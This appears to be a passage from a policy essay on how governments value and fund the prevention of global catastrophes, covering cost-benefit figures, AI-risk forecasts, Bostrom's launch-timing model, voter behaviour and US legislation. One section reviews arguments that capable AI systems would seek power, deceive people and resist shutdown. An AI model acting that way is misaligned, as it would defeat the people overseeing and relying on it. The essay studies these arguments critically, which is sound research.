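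Ord himself has argued that officials should judge each measure separately, and that if the average measure only just passes a cost-benefit test, the weaker ones probably fail. He adds that the package is much harder to justify in other countries. Britain has about a fifth of America's population and values a statistical life at about a fifth as much, so the same package would bring it roughly a twenty-fifth of the benefit. Shulman and Thornley propose that countries share the cost.

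Another argument for preventing pandemics does not rely on guesses about unprecedented events. One estimate put the total cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. A pandemic that bad comes about once a century, so the yearly risk is about 1 per cent. Lowering it to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than Shulman and Thornley's pandemic measures would cost. A government could therefore justify these measures, the largest part of the package, without believing that an engineered plague might kill billions. It would still need evidence that they cut the risk of ordinary pandemics by a fifth. Shulman and Thornley consider a cut of that size easy to achieve but do not show that the measures would achieve it.

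### What voters would accept

Shulman and Thornley think the limited demands of cost-benefit analysis are an advantage. They call a policy "democratically unacceptable" if a democratic government could not adopt it and keep it in place, and they object that the longtermist argument overshoots by demanding too much of citizens. Cost-benefit analysis avoids this problem because it starts from what citizens are willing to pay, so the policies it supports rarely require much more of them than is in their own interest. It is also familiar, because presidents since Reagan have required federal agencies to carry out such analyses for major regulations, and courts have struck down rules when agencies gave the results too little attention.

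They also argue that a government would give up little safety by stopping there, because the cheapest measures provide most of the achievable reduction in risk, and each measure leaves less risk for the next to remove. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than a thousand people this decade, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak leads to an existential catastrophe. The total risk is then 1 per cent. Safer research might halve the first chance, and early detection might halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point, but the second to be adopted would remove only a quarter of a point.

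Refuges, in which a few people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild, are an exception. They would do little for most people alive today, so the ordinary test gives them almost no value. Shulman and Thornley would fund them out of what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. The Justice Department has counted this kind of willingness to pay before. When it analyzed rules on access for disabled people, it included what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year for humanity's long-term future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Advocates of longtermism could try to persuade citizens to pay more, but Shulman and Thornley want them to promise not to push governments to spend more than citizens are willing to pay.

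Ord rejects the charge of overshooting. He argues that people can value present and future lives equally and still limit what a state may demand of its citizens, just as they can care equally about foreigners without wanting to give them the whole national budget. His own proposals are not extreme. In *The Precipice* he wrote that the world spent less than a thousandth of one per cent of its output on existential risk, and suggested raising this at least a hundredfold and perhaps eventually to 1 per cent. Shulman and Thornley's package would take about 0.2 per cent of American output a year. Ord also thinks it is democratic for leaders to appeal to the interests of future people, since voters often admire politicians who lead on moral questions.

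Thornley replied that they had never objected to such appeals, only to governments going far beyond what citizens will pay for. He added that a government cannot use the more moderate moral arguments to work out how much risk a billion dollars must remove to justify the spending. This is a real gap in Ord's position, since a target of 1 per cent of output is a judgement about proportion and does not follow from any estimate of what the money would buy. But the cost-benefit rule gives clear guidance only if someone can estimate how much the spending would reduce the risk.

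### Where the baseline comes from

Shulman and Thornley derive their figure of 1.85 per cent from three of Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3 per cent chance of one from an engineered pandemic, and a 5 per cent chance of a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83 per cent. That leaves a 17 per cent chance of at least one, or 1.85 per cent a decade if the risk is constant. An American alive today would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

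AI accounts for more than half of this baseline, and without it the figure falls to about 0.8 per cent a decade. Ord reached his 10 per cent by multiplying a 50 per cent chance that AI matches human abilities across the board by 2120 by a 20 per cent chance that this leads to an existential catastrophe. Both numbers are his own judgements, though other people have made similar ones. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the risk at more than 10 per cent by 2070, and in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers the median answer was 5 per cent for human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. However, researchers in an earlier survey of this kind gave implausibly different answers to slightly different wordings.

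Estimates of the risk of nuclear war can draw on past accidents, false alarms and the Cuban Missile Crisis, but they are no closer together. The engineer Martin Hellman put the yearly chance that a crisis like the Cuban one leads to an American–Russian nuclear war at between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent, or 2 to 39 per cent over a century. The calculation also treats every full-scale nuclear war as one that kills 5 billion people. Shulman's own lower estimate of the deaths suggests that such a war might fall short of that threshold, in which case the baseline risk would drop to about 1.35 per cent a decade.

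The median estimates at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes were a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people before 2100 and a 2 per cent chance that one would cause human extinction by then. People who attend such a conference may be more worried about catastrophes than most people are.

### The forecasting tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament to find out whether experts with opposing views could persuade one another. The 169 participants were either specialists in the risks or "superforecasters", generalists with strong records of predicting events such as elections and wars. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic, above all about AI. The participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but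 after four months neither side had changed the other's views much.

The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent, according to the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Estimates also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the specialists gave 12 per cent or more, and another quarter gave 0.25 per cent or less.

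By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* sets out the results. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than specialists. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had put the chance of this at 2.3 per cent and specialists at 8.6 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, compared with 24.6 per cent for specialists.

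Someone who thought extinction from AI unlikely because they expected slow progress now has a reason to raise their estimate. But the results do not show that the specialists were right about the danger. Specialists expected too much progress in other fields. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, while the actual cost was $7.50. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of the long-term risks, so the short-term record cannot be used to choose between 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent.

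### Whether governments should use such numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. They see three ways a forecaster could justify such a number. One is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing like human extinction from AI has happened. Another is to calculate from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how rare large ones must be. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or whether people will lose control of it. The third is personal judgement, which might deserve trust if the forecaster had a good record.

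They argue that no track record could be long enough to show whether a forecaster is accurate about very small risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. The second would put a one-in-a-million risk at 1 per cent. Yet under one common scoring rule it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show with confidence that the first is better, and under another about a trillion. The first rule also encourages forecasters to overstate rare risks, because someone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, while someone who rates rare events too highly loses almost nothing. People who worry about AI may also be more likely to take up AI research or forecasting.

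Narayanan and Kapoor's deeper objection is that restrictions based on guesses about risk are not legitimate, because a state that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept. They oppose restrictions on AI development and favour policies that work across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defends forecasts of rare and unprecedented events as useful for policy. She argues that numbers, unlike vague warnings, let people check who predicts AI progress well. The tournament weakens this defence, because how well forecasters predicted AI progress was unrelated to their views of the long-term risk. Aryeh Englander made a better reply in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. If nobody can say how large the risk is, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in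 their claims that restricting AI is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. Englander asks that policies also do more good than harm if the risk turns out to be high.

Shulman and Thornley argue instead that a government often needs only some confidence that the risk is above a low threshold, not an accurate probability. Spread over the rest of the century, the specialists' 3 per cent comes to about 0.4 per cent a decade, and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent to about 0.05 per cent. Spending $10 billion on AI safety breaks even if it lowers the decade's risk by 0.0015 percentage points, which is about 0.4 per cent of the risk on the specialists' estimate and about 3 per cent on the superforecasters'. Someone who thinks the research would remove a twentieth of the risk should therefore fund it on either estimate, even though the two differ by a factor of eight.

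This answer works well for cheap measures, but a ban on advanced AI could cost trillions of dollars in lost output, and whether it was worthwhile would depend heavily on which group was right. The threshold also does not help estimate how much of the risk a given programme would remove. Shulman and Thornley have only their own judgement for that, whereas forecasters at least debate how likely a catastrophe is.

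### Whether AI systems would seek power

The reasoning behind estimates of AI risk usually relies on "instrumental convergence", the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so a very capable system will seek it whatever its final goal is. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this idea combines claims of very different strength. The weakest, that power would help most agents achieve their goals, is easy to accept. It is harder to show that they would pursue power, because agents have more than one goal. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for existential risk needs a still stronger claim, that many kinds of AI system would seek so much power that they would permanently disempower humanity.

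Advocates often support that claim with cases in which training gave a system the wrong goal, such as a game-playing program that learned to run to the right instead of to the coin. Thorstad replies that such systems are very simple. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to test drugs on them. When Thorstad put that plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, it refused on moral grounds.

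This is weak evidence, because it shows only that the model can recognise the right answer. The worry is about what a system does when it pursues a goal over a long period and could gain from hiding its aims. Thorstad accepts that such a system would have reason to deceive people.

Thorstad's criticism of the mathematical arguments is stronger. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems about an agent that can let itself be shut down or go on to places with more options. If the agent's values are shuffled among all the possible outcomes, most arrangements favour staying on, because there are more outcomes on that side. Thorstad points out that one could reverse the result by adding many harmless outcomes to the shutdown side, such as different ways of counting sheep. Counting arrangements also gives little evidence about which values training will produce. Someone who would help an old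 woman across the road could in theory have had the opposite values and preferred to rob her, but that doesn't mean they are helpful only by luck.

If Thorstad is right, Ord's estimate of a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe from human-level AI lacks one of its main supports. Thorstad argues that the case for this risk is unproven, not that AI is safe. He concludes that people need better arguments than they have given so far to justify the current level of political concern.

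Better evidence might narrow the dispute. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments that guests on a popular technology podcast gave about AI. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current systems can do, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, however, and the forecasting tournament showed that such disagreements are hard to settle even among people who spend months trying.

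### What delay would cost the living

Counting only people alive today can also support the opposite conclusion about AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligent AI to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and AI that far surpassed human scientists might cure most of what kills them. Anyone who delays it to make it safer has to count the people who die in the meantime.

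His simplest model compares launching such a system now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left without it. Bostrom supposes that if people survive the launch, medicine will keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching lengthens lives on average whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

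Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had already found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that people who cared only about their own survival should accept even more. A more realistic choice is how long to wait while researchers make the system safer. The table shows some optimal waiting times from Bostrom's model.

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
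|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting does little good if safety work progresses very slowly, and need not last long if it progresses very quickly. Bostrom thinks the fastest progress will come once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore favours moving quickly until then and pausing for some months or a few years before full use. He also warns that a pause could backfire, for example by pushing development into secret military programmes or less careful countries, or by turning into a permanent ban. He does not think the models are enough to justify any particular policy.

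The waiting times depend heavily on how Bostrom treats ordinary deaths. In his formula, it pays to wait until the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ is the rate after it, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. He sets *m*₀ at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, as if everyone had the same chance of dying every year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8 per cent of the world's people, because most of them are still far from old age. When safety work cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, Bostrom's death rate makes it best to launch once the risk is down to about 19 per cent. The actual death rate lowers that to 6 or 7 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best wait grows from eight months to roughly ten years.

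Discounting matters too. If people value future years of life at 7 per cent less for each year they have to wait, the rate in Shulman and Thornley's cautious case, the highest acceptable risk in the simplest model falls from 97 per cent to about 26. (The official 7 per cent partly reflects what money could earn elsewhere, so it may be too high for this purpose.)

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who credits Bostrom with shaping his own views on AI, objects to Bostrom's whole approach. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Many people also care about what happens after they die, which Bostrom deliberately leaves out. Above all, Häggström thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and Bostrom does not discuss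 consent.

Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can also stand for the share of people whom the launch would kill. Read that way, the model makes launching the better choice even if it is certain to kill 96 per cent of humanity, as long as the survivors live for 1,400 years. Few people would approve of that, so most people must care about more than average life expectancy. Bostrom, like Shulman and Thornley, counts only people alive today. But Shulman and Thornley use the value of a statistical life, which reflects what people choose when they face small risks, while Bostrom calculates what would give people the most years.

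The disagreement is about delaying AI, which most of Shulman and Thornley's AI proposals would not do. Research that makes AI safer is also valuable in Bostrom's model. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and research reduces it by 50 per cent a year instead of 10 per cent, the optimal wait before launch falls from 9.4 years to 3.9, and the risk at launch falls from about 19 per cent to about 3 per cent.

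## Why voters and states underinvest in preventing rare catastrophes

Using cautious figures, Shulman and Thornley find that the United States could spend $400 billion on preventing global catastrophes and save American lives worth $646 billion. They conclude that the country is "seriously underspending". If they are right, the reasons lie partly in how states deal with one another and partly in how voters judge politicians. Voters may also have sensible doubts about whether the spending is worth the money.

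### Countries that benefit without paying

Safety from global catastrophe is a global public good, meaning that every country benefits whether or not it helped pay. If wastewater monitoring in the United States stops a pandemic early, Brazil avoids it too. A government that counts only the benefits to its own citizens will therefore undervalue the monitoring.

Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk of a global catastrophe (at least 5 billion deaths) by 0.1 percentage points over a decade. The benefit to the United States is $646 billion, so it would lose $354 billion if it paid the whole cost. But the measure saves 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, of which only 181,500, less than 4 per cent, are American. A coalition of countries that split the cost could gain more than it spent.

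Ord estimated that Britain would get roughly a twenty-fifth of the American benefit, so its share in this example would be about $26 billion. If the United States paid $600 billion and sixteen countries in Britain's position paid $25 billion each, the coalition would raise the full $1 trillion and every member would gain. But each of the sixteen would gain more by dropping out and letting the others make up the difference. The United States could cover one missing share and still gain $21 billion, but covering two would leave it $4 billion worse off. Great-power rivalry makes such bargains harder, because some of the countries with the most to contribute are military competitors.

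A government could also count foreign lives in its cost-benefit analyses. The Biden administration did something similar when it included harm to people abroad in its estimate of the damage from carbon dioxide. Counting them would make the trillion-dollar measure look worthwhile to American officials, though American taxpayers would still pay for it.

The public-goods problem explains why Britain would not pay for the $400 billion package alone. But on Shulman and Thornley's figures, Americans would gain even if they paid for all of it themselves, so we have to look to domestic politics to explain why the United States has not done so.

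### Relief, prevention and votes

The best-known evidence that democracies neglect prevention comes from floods, storms and other ordinary disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined American counties' presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They compared each county with itself over time, allowing for nationwide swings, to see whether the president's party did better when the county had received more money in the three years before an election.

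Increasing relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person raised the vote share of the president's party by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 spent. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes.

Yet preparedness was very good value. Healy and Malhotra found that raising preparedness spending by 1 per cent over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105 per cent. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the reduction was worth $49.4 million. One per cent of preparedness spending was $6.7 million, so each dollar prevented $7.37 of damage in a single cycle. Flood defences keep working in later cycles, though they wear out. Assuming 4 per cent interest and 6 per cent depreciation a year, each dollar returns about $15 in total. That is an average over past projects, and the next dollar would return somewhat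 less if officials had already chosen the most urgent ones.

Politicians behaved as these incentives would suggest. Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. In the three years before the 1988 election it spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. Before the 2004 election it spent 5 cents, most of it on grants to fire departments that had more to do with terrorism than with natural disasters.

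Why voters behaved this way is less clear. They did not reward preparedness projects even when these started and finished within one term, which suggests that benefits arriving after the president who paid for them has left office are not the whole explanation. They also did not respond to especially large projects, which should have been easier to notice. The strongest pattern was that voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals but not relief that paid for shared goods such as clearing debris. This is discouraging for anyone who wants governments to prevent global catastrophes, since that kind of safety is almost entirely a shared good. The data contain too little preparedness spending that went directly to individuals to show whether voters would reward it.

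### Do voters really prefer relief?

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) argues that political scientists have misread these results, and that voters may fail to reward prevention because they don't know it has happened. Relief follows a disaster that is already in the news, but few journalists report on a levee that holds.

Researchers surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention before relief, and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. Majorities chose prevention even among Trump voters and people with little trust in government. Respondents also rated imaginary governors running for re-election, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Raising spending on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as raising spending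 on relief.

Survey answers don't commit anyone to spending, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found eleven general-election referendums since 1990 in which state legislatures had asked voters to approve spending on disaster preparedness alone. Voters passed 82 per cent of them, compared with 75 per cent of all such referendums. One approved measure committed Texas to spending $800 million on flood control. The sample is small, and politicians may have delayed some of these votes until a recent disaster made approval likely.

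The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Respondents in the experiment got a clear description of what each imaginary governor had done, which real voters rarely get. They also received no relief cheques, which mattered most in the election data. So people may well prefer prevention when they think about it and still vote for the party that sent them money.

Politicians also seem to misread voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that state legislators typically think the public cares more about relief than preparedness. When they told members of the public what their state spent on each, people on average wanted it to spend about six times as much on both. If legislators underestimate the demand for prevention, they have little reason to publicise their work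 on it, and voters then have little chance to reward that work.

Better publicity might solve that problem for floods. It is harder to say whether it would work for an engineered plague or an AI failure, because the people in these surveys were thinking of disasters they had seen.

### Disasters that nobody has lived through

In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, Wiener (2016) describes how people misjudge and mismanage catastrophes that are too rare to learn from, which he attributes to habits of mind and political forces. This differs from the tragedy of the commons, in which many people each have a reason to overuse something they share, such as a fishery, until they ruin it. Societies can learn to prevent that because they see the fish disappear and can agree on limits.

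Recent disasters shape disaster policy. Officials at the US Federal Emergency Management Agency told Healy and Malhotra that the move towards relief came partly from public criticism after the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992. Critics had complained about poor help for victims, so the government improved that help. Until 1995 it paid for local measures against future damage mainly in places that had just suffered a disaster. After the attacks of September 2001, money for fire departments rose so sharply that total preparedness spending per person doubled between the 2000 and 2004 election cycles, while spending on preparing for natural disasters fell by two-thirds.

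Voters have no memory of a catastrophe that has never happened, and there are no past victims to lobby for protection against it. Farmers who have lost a crop know they were harmed and can press for compensation, but people whom a safer laboratory saves from a plague never find out that it saved them.

Voters and governments also lack feedback on whether prevention works. Healy and Malhotra could estimate the return on flood defences because floods and storms strike hundreds of counties every year, with and without defences. Nobody can do the same for global catastrophes. On Shulman and Thornley's baseline, the world has a 98.15 per cent chance of getting through the next decade without one. If their package lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, the chance rises to 98.25 per cent. Voters would almost certainly see no catastrophe whether the government had spent $400 billion well, wasted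 it or never spent it.

Wiener considers this inability to learn the best argument for acting in advance, better than the more common argument that the risks are uncertain. People can safely resolve many uncertainties by trial and error. But he also warns that precautions need careful analysis, because a society may pick the wrong priorities or reduce one catastrophic risk by increasing another. The lack of feedback also makes such mistakes hard to notice, so a useless programme against extinction could run for decades without anyone being able to show that it was useless.

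### Short terms and people who cannot vote

At Shulman and Thornley's rate of risk, the chance of a global catastrophe during an American president's four-year term is about 0.7 per cent. A president who does nothing to prevent one will therefore almost certainly leave office before anyone suffers for it, while one who raises taxes to pay for prevention will face angry voters within months. Even for ordinary disasters, about half of the $15 return on each dollar spent on preparedness comes after the first election cycle in which the spending reduces damage.

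Shortsightedness explains the behaviour of politicians better than that of voters. If voters cared too much about the present, they should respond most strongly to spending just before an election. Healy and Malhotra found that spending in the last year had about the same effect as spending over three years, and concluded that shortsightedness probably does not explain their results. Gilens and colleagues cite other research in which people discounted the future much less when thinking about environmental policy than about their own finances.

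Later generations cannot vote, so they cannot punish a government today for neglecting a danger that grows slowly, and people who never come to exist cannot complain. This matters most for measures such as refuges, whose benefits go mainly to the distant future, and much less for preventing a catastrophe in the next ten years. Shulman and Thornley calculate that if the United States prevented a global catastrophe in 2035, about 80 per cent of the years of life it saved would belong to Americans already alive in 2025. Because present voters have most of the stake in preventing such a near-term catastrophe, the absence of future voters cannot be the main reason for neglecting it.

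### What people agree with and what they put first

Poll results on AI vary widely with how the question is asked, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) collects several polls that used the same wording. Each asked whether people agreed with a 2023 statement by AI experts and industry leaders that preventing extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July 2023, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed, and in 2024, about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares asked people who had come to hear Soares argue at Harvard that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Of the 89 who answered both before and after the event, 93 per cent agreed beforehand and 96 per cent afterwards.

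These groups are too different to show a trend, and the people at the Harvard event had chosen to attend. A national poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC is a better guide to opinion in 2026. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that in October 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the speed about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, but only about half said it about promoting innovation.

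People answer differently when they have to name a problem themselves. Every month the polling company Gallup asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, without offering a list. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* gives these results for September 2026. People could name more than one problem.

| Problem | Share naming it |
|---|---|
| Economic problems of all kinds | 31% |
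| The government or poor leadership | 30% |
| Immigration | 10% |
| War in the Middle East | 7% |
| War in general, or fear of war | 2% |
| The environment, pollution or climate change | 1% |
| Advances in computers and technology | 1% |
| Cancer, diseases and viruses | Under 0.5% |

The figure for technology never rose above 1 per cent between January and September 2026, and in most months it was below half a per cent. Gallup interviewed 1,200 adults for its July poll, so a result that small represents only a handful of people. Some worries about AI may be counted in other rows, since a person who fears losing a job to a machine might answer "jobs". Even so, the gap between eight in ten and one in a hundred is too large for sorting errors to explain.

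In Cold War surveys, many people similarly feared nuclear war, but few named it as a top national problem. In the 2026 figures, too, more respondents named an actual war in the Middle East than the general fear of war.

The midterm elections of November 2026 followed the same pattern, with the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran leading voters' priorities (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). In the spring, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters. Inflation and the cost of living were named by 93 per cent, and AI or data centres by 6 per cent. When Pew Research Center asked which party people agreed with on AI policy, 51 per cent said neither, so a voter worried about AI may see no obvious way to vote on the issue.

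The two kinds of poll are compatible. People can easily agree with the 2023 statement, which puts AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, while rarely thinking about any of them. They also don't have to accept any tradeoff, because the question mentions no taxes or cuts to other programmes. Gallup's question measures what is on people's minds, and someone could support spending billions of dollars on AI safety without naming technology as the country's main problem. A politician who reads only the first kind of poll will expect more reward for acting than voters are likely to give, though reading only the second may lead them to overlook how little resistance there would be.

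### Whether the low ranking is a mistake

People who give extinction a low priority may do so because they doubt that the danger is large or that their government would reduce it, not because they are biased. Experts give them some reason for doubt. Shulman and Thornley call the estimates for AI "the most speculative" of the three they use. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Kestin and Soares cite, the median answer for extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5 per cent, while the average was 16.2 per cent, pulled up by a minority with very high estimates. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a much lower figure, and a voter who shares their view can rationally worry more about the rent.

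Wiener notes that the public usually worries more than experts about dangers it has experienced, but less about rare catastrophes. This could be because the public overlooks what experts can see, or because people who already worry about extinction are more likely to become experts on it.

The Harvard event illustrates how hard it is to tell these apart. Of the fifteen people who had previously heard only a little about the arguments, nine gave a higher probability of catastrophe afterwards and none gave a lower one. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. An advocate could say that newcomers had neglected the danger only because nobody had explained it to them. A sceptic could answer that a persuasive speaker spent about an hour swaying people who did not yet know the counterarguments. Social pressure may also have influenced the answers,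 although the poll was anonymous.

Doubt that the danger is real does not explain the neglect of flood defences or pandemic prevention well. Floods happen, and flood defences saved several times what they cost but won no votes. After COVID-19 hardly anyone could think pandemics imaginary, and Gilens and colleagues found that even in the groups most sceptical of prevention, majorities thought the government should have spent more beforehand. Yet in 2026 almost nobody named disease as the country's main problem. Doubt is a much more plausible explanation for the neglect of AI risk, because an AI catastrophe has no precedent and specialists' estimates of its probability differ by large factors. The evidence that voters undervalue prevention comes from familiar disasters, and applying it to human extinction assumes that the risk is large enough to deserve more attention than it gets.

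How much this matters depends on what advocates want from voters. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost less than $40 billion a year, and voters could support it while ranking it far below healthcare. A campaign to make humanity's survival the first aim of politics would have to change voters' priorities, since few now rank it near the top.

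## What governments have built: the US catastrophic-risk law, asteroid defence and biosecurity

Governments have built some protection against global catastrophes despite weak demand from voters, but the results are very uneven. The United States has a law on catastrophic risk in general, and its main visible product so far is a report. Astronomers working with NASA have found nearly all the asteroids big enough to cause a global disaster. Governments have spent huge sums on pandemics, but mostly after one had started.

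### Three layers of defence

A simple model from Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, makes these efforts easier to compare. An event can wipe out humanity only if three defences fail. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response keeps it from reaching a global scale. Resilience keeps some people alive and able to rebuild if it does. The chance that a given danger causes extinction is therefore

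*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*,

where *c* is the chance that prevention fails, *g* is the chance that response then fails too, and *e* is the chance that resilience fails after both.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance this century that someone releases an engineered virus, a 20 per cent chance that the outbreak then becomes a global catastrophe, and a 1 per cent chance that such a catastrophe ends in extinction. The risk of extinction by this route is the product of the three, 0.02 per cent, or 1 in 5,000. Halving any one of them lowers it to 1 in 10,000. Planners should therefore compare proportional cuts rather than percentage points. Cutting the chance of a release by five points halves the risk of extinction, but the same cut to the chance of a global catastrophe lowers it by only a quarter.

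Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would normally spread a budget across all three layers of defence, because the first improvements to any layer are usually the cheapest. If the first halving of a layer's chance of failure costs $1 billion and the second costs $2 billion, a government with $3 billion could halve one layer's chance twice, leaving a quarter of the original risk, or halve all three once, leaving an eighth. With only $1 billion, it could improve just one layer.

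A large asteroid is an exception because it does worldwide damage as soon as it lands. Its *g* is therefore close to 1, and no amount of emergency planning is likely to halve it. For asteroids, the money should go on finding and deflecting them, and on food supplies for survivors.

The model is a limited guide for governments. A measure that strengthens one layer can weaken another. For instance, travel restrictions might slow an epidemic but also slow research into a treatment. The model also measures only extinction, and most governments care at least as much about the deaths of their own citizens. In the example above, the chance of a global catastrophe is 10 per cent of 20 per cent, or 2 per cent, whatever the value of *e*. A refuge for a few hundred people could halve the risk of extinction without reducing the chance of a global catastrophe.

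Some kinds of resilience, such as the ability to grow food without imports, would help far more people. *No Place to Hide*, a review of how different regions would cope with nuclear war, eruptions, pandemics and other disasters, found no place on Earth that could withstand all of them. Australia could cope with the widest range, but even it would need trade and help from other countries.

### A law about every catastrophe at once

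In June 2022, Republican senator Rob Portman introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act with Democrat Gary Peters and two other senators. Congress passed a revised version that December with support from both parties (Pielke 2024, *Global Existential Risks*). The Act is now in Title 6 of the U.S. Code and gives the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) four main tasks.

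1. They must assess global catastrophic and existential risk within a year, and again every ten years. The assessment has to include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, a list of possible threats that covers even very unlikely ones, and a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall over the next decade.
2. They must add an annex to the federal government's emergency plans, with a strategy for keeping civilians alive and healthy after a catastrophe in the United States.
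3. FEMA must test the strategy in a national exercise within a year of adding the annex.
4. The department must report to Congress on the strategy and the exercise within a year of holding it.

The strategy must assume that a catastrophe has destroyed or shut down several levels of infrastructure, which may include power, transport and water. It must also assume that state and local governments are barely working, and that the armed forces are fighting elsewhere or otherwise unable to help much. In the defence-in-depth model, this is planning for response and resilience, and the Act does not order any agency to make a catastrophe less likely.

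The original bill, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), was stronger. It would have required the president to set up a committee of senior officials from across the government within 90 days and deliver the strategy within a year. It also called for a report, with a proposed budget, on whether the government could keep working through a global catastrophe. A Senate committee struck out that text. The final version, in the U.S. Code, gives the Secretary of Homeland Security no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports, and it sets no date for the annex. The deadline for the exercise depends on the annex, and the deadline for the final report depends on the exercise, so neither deadline can take effect until officials write the annex.

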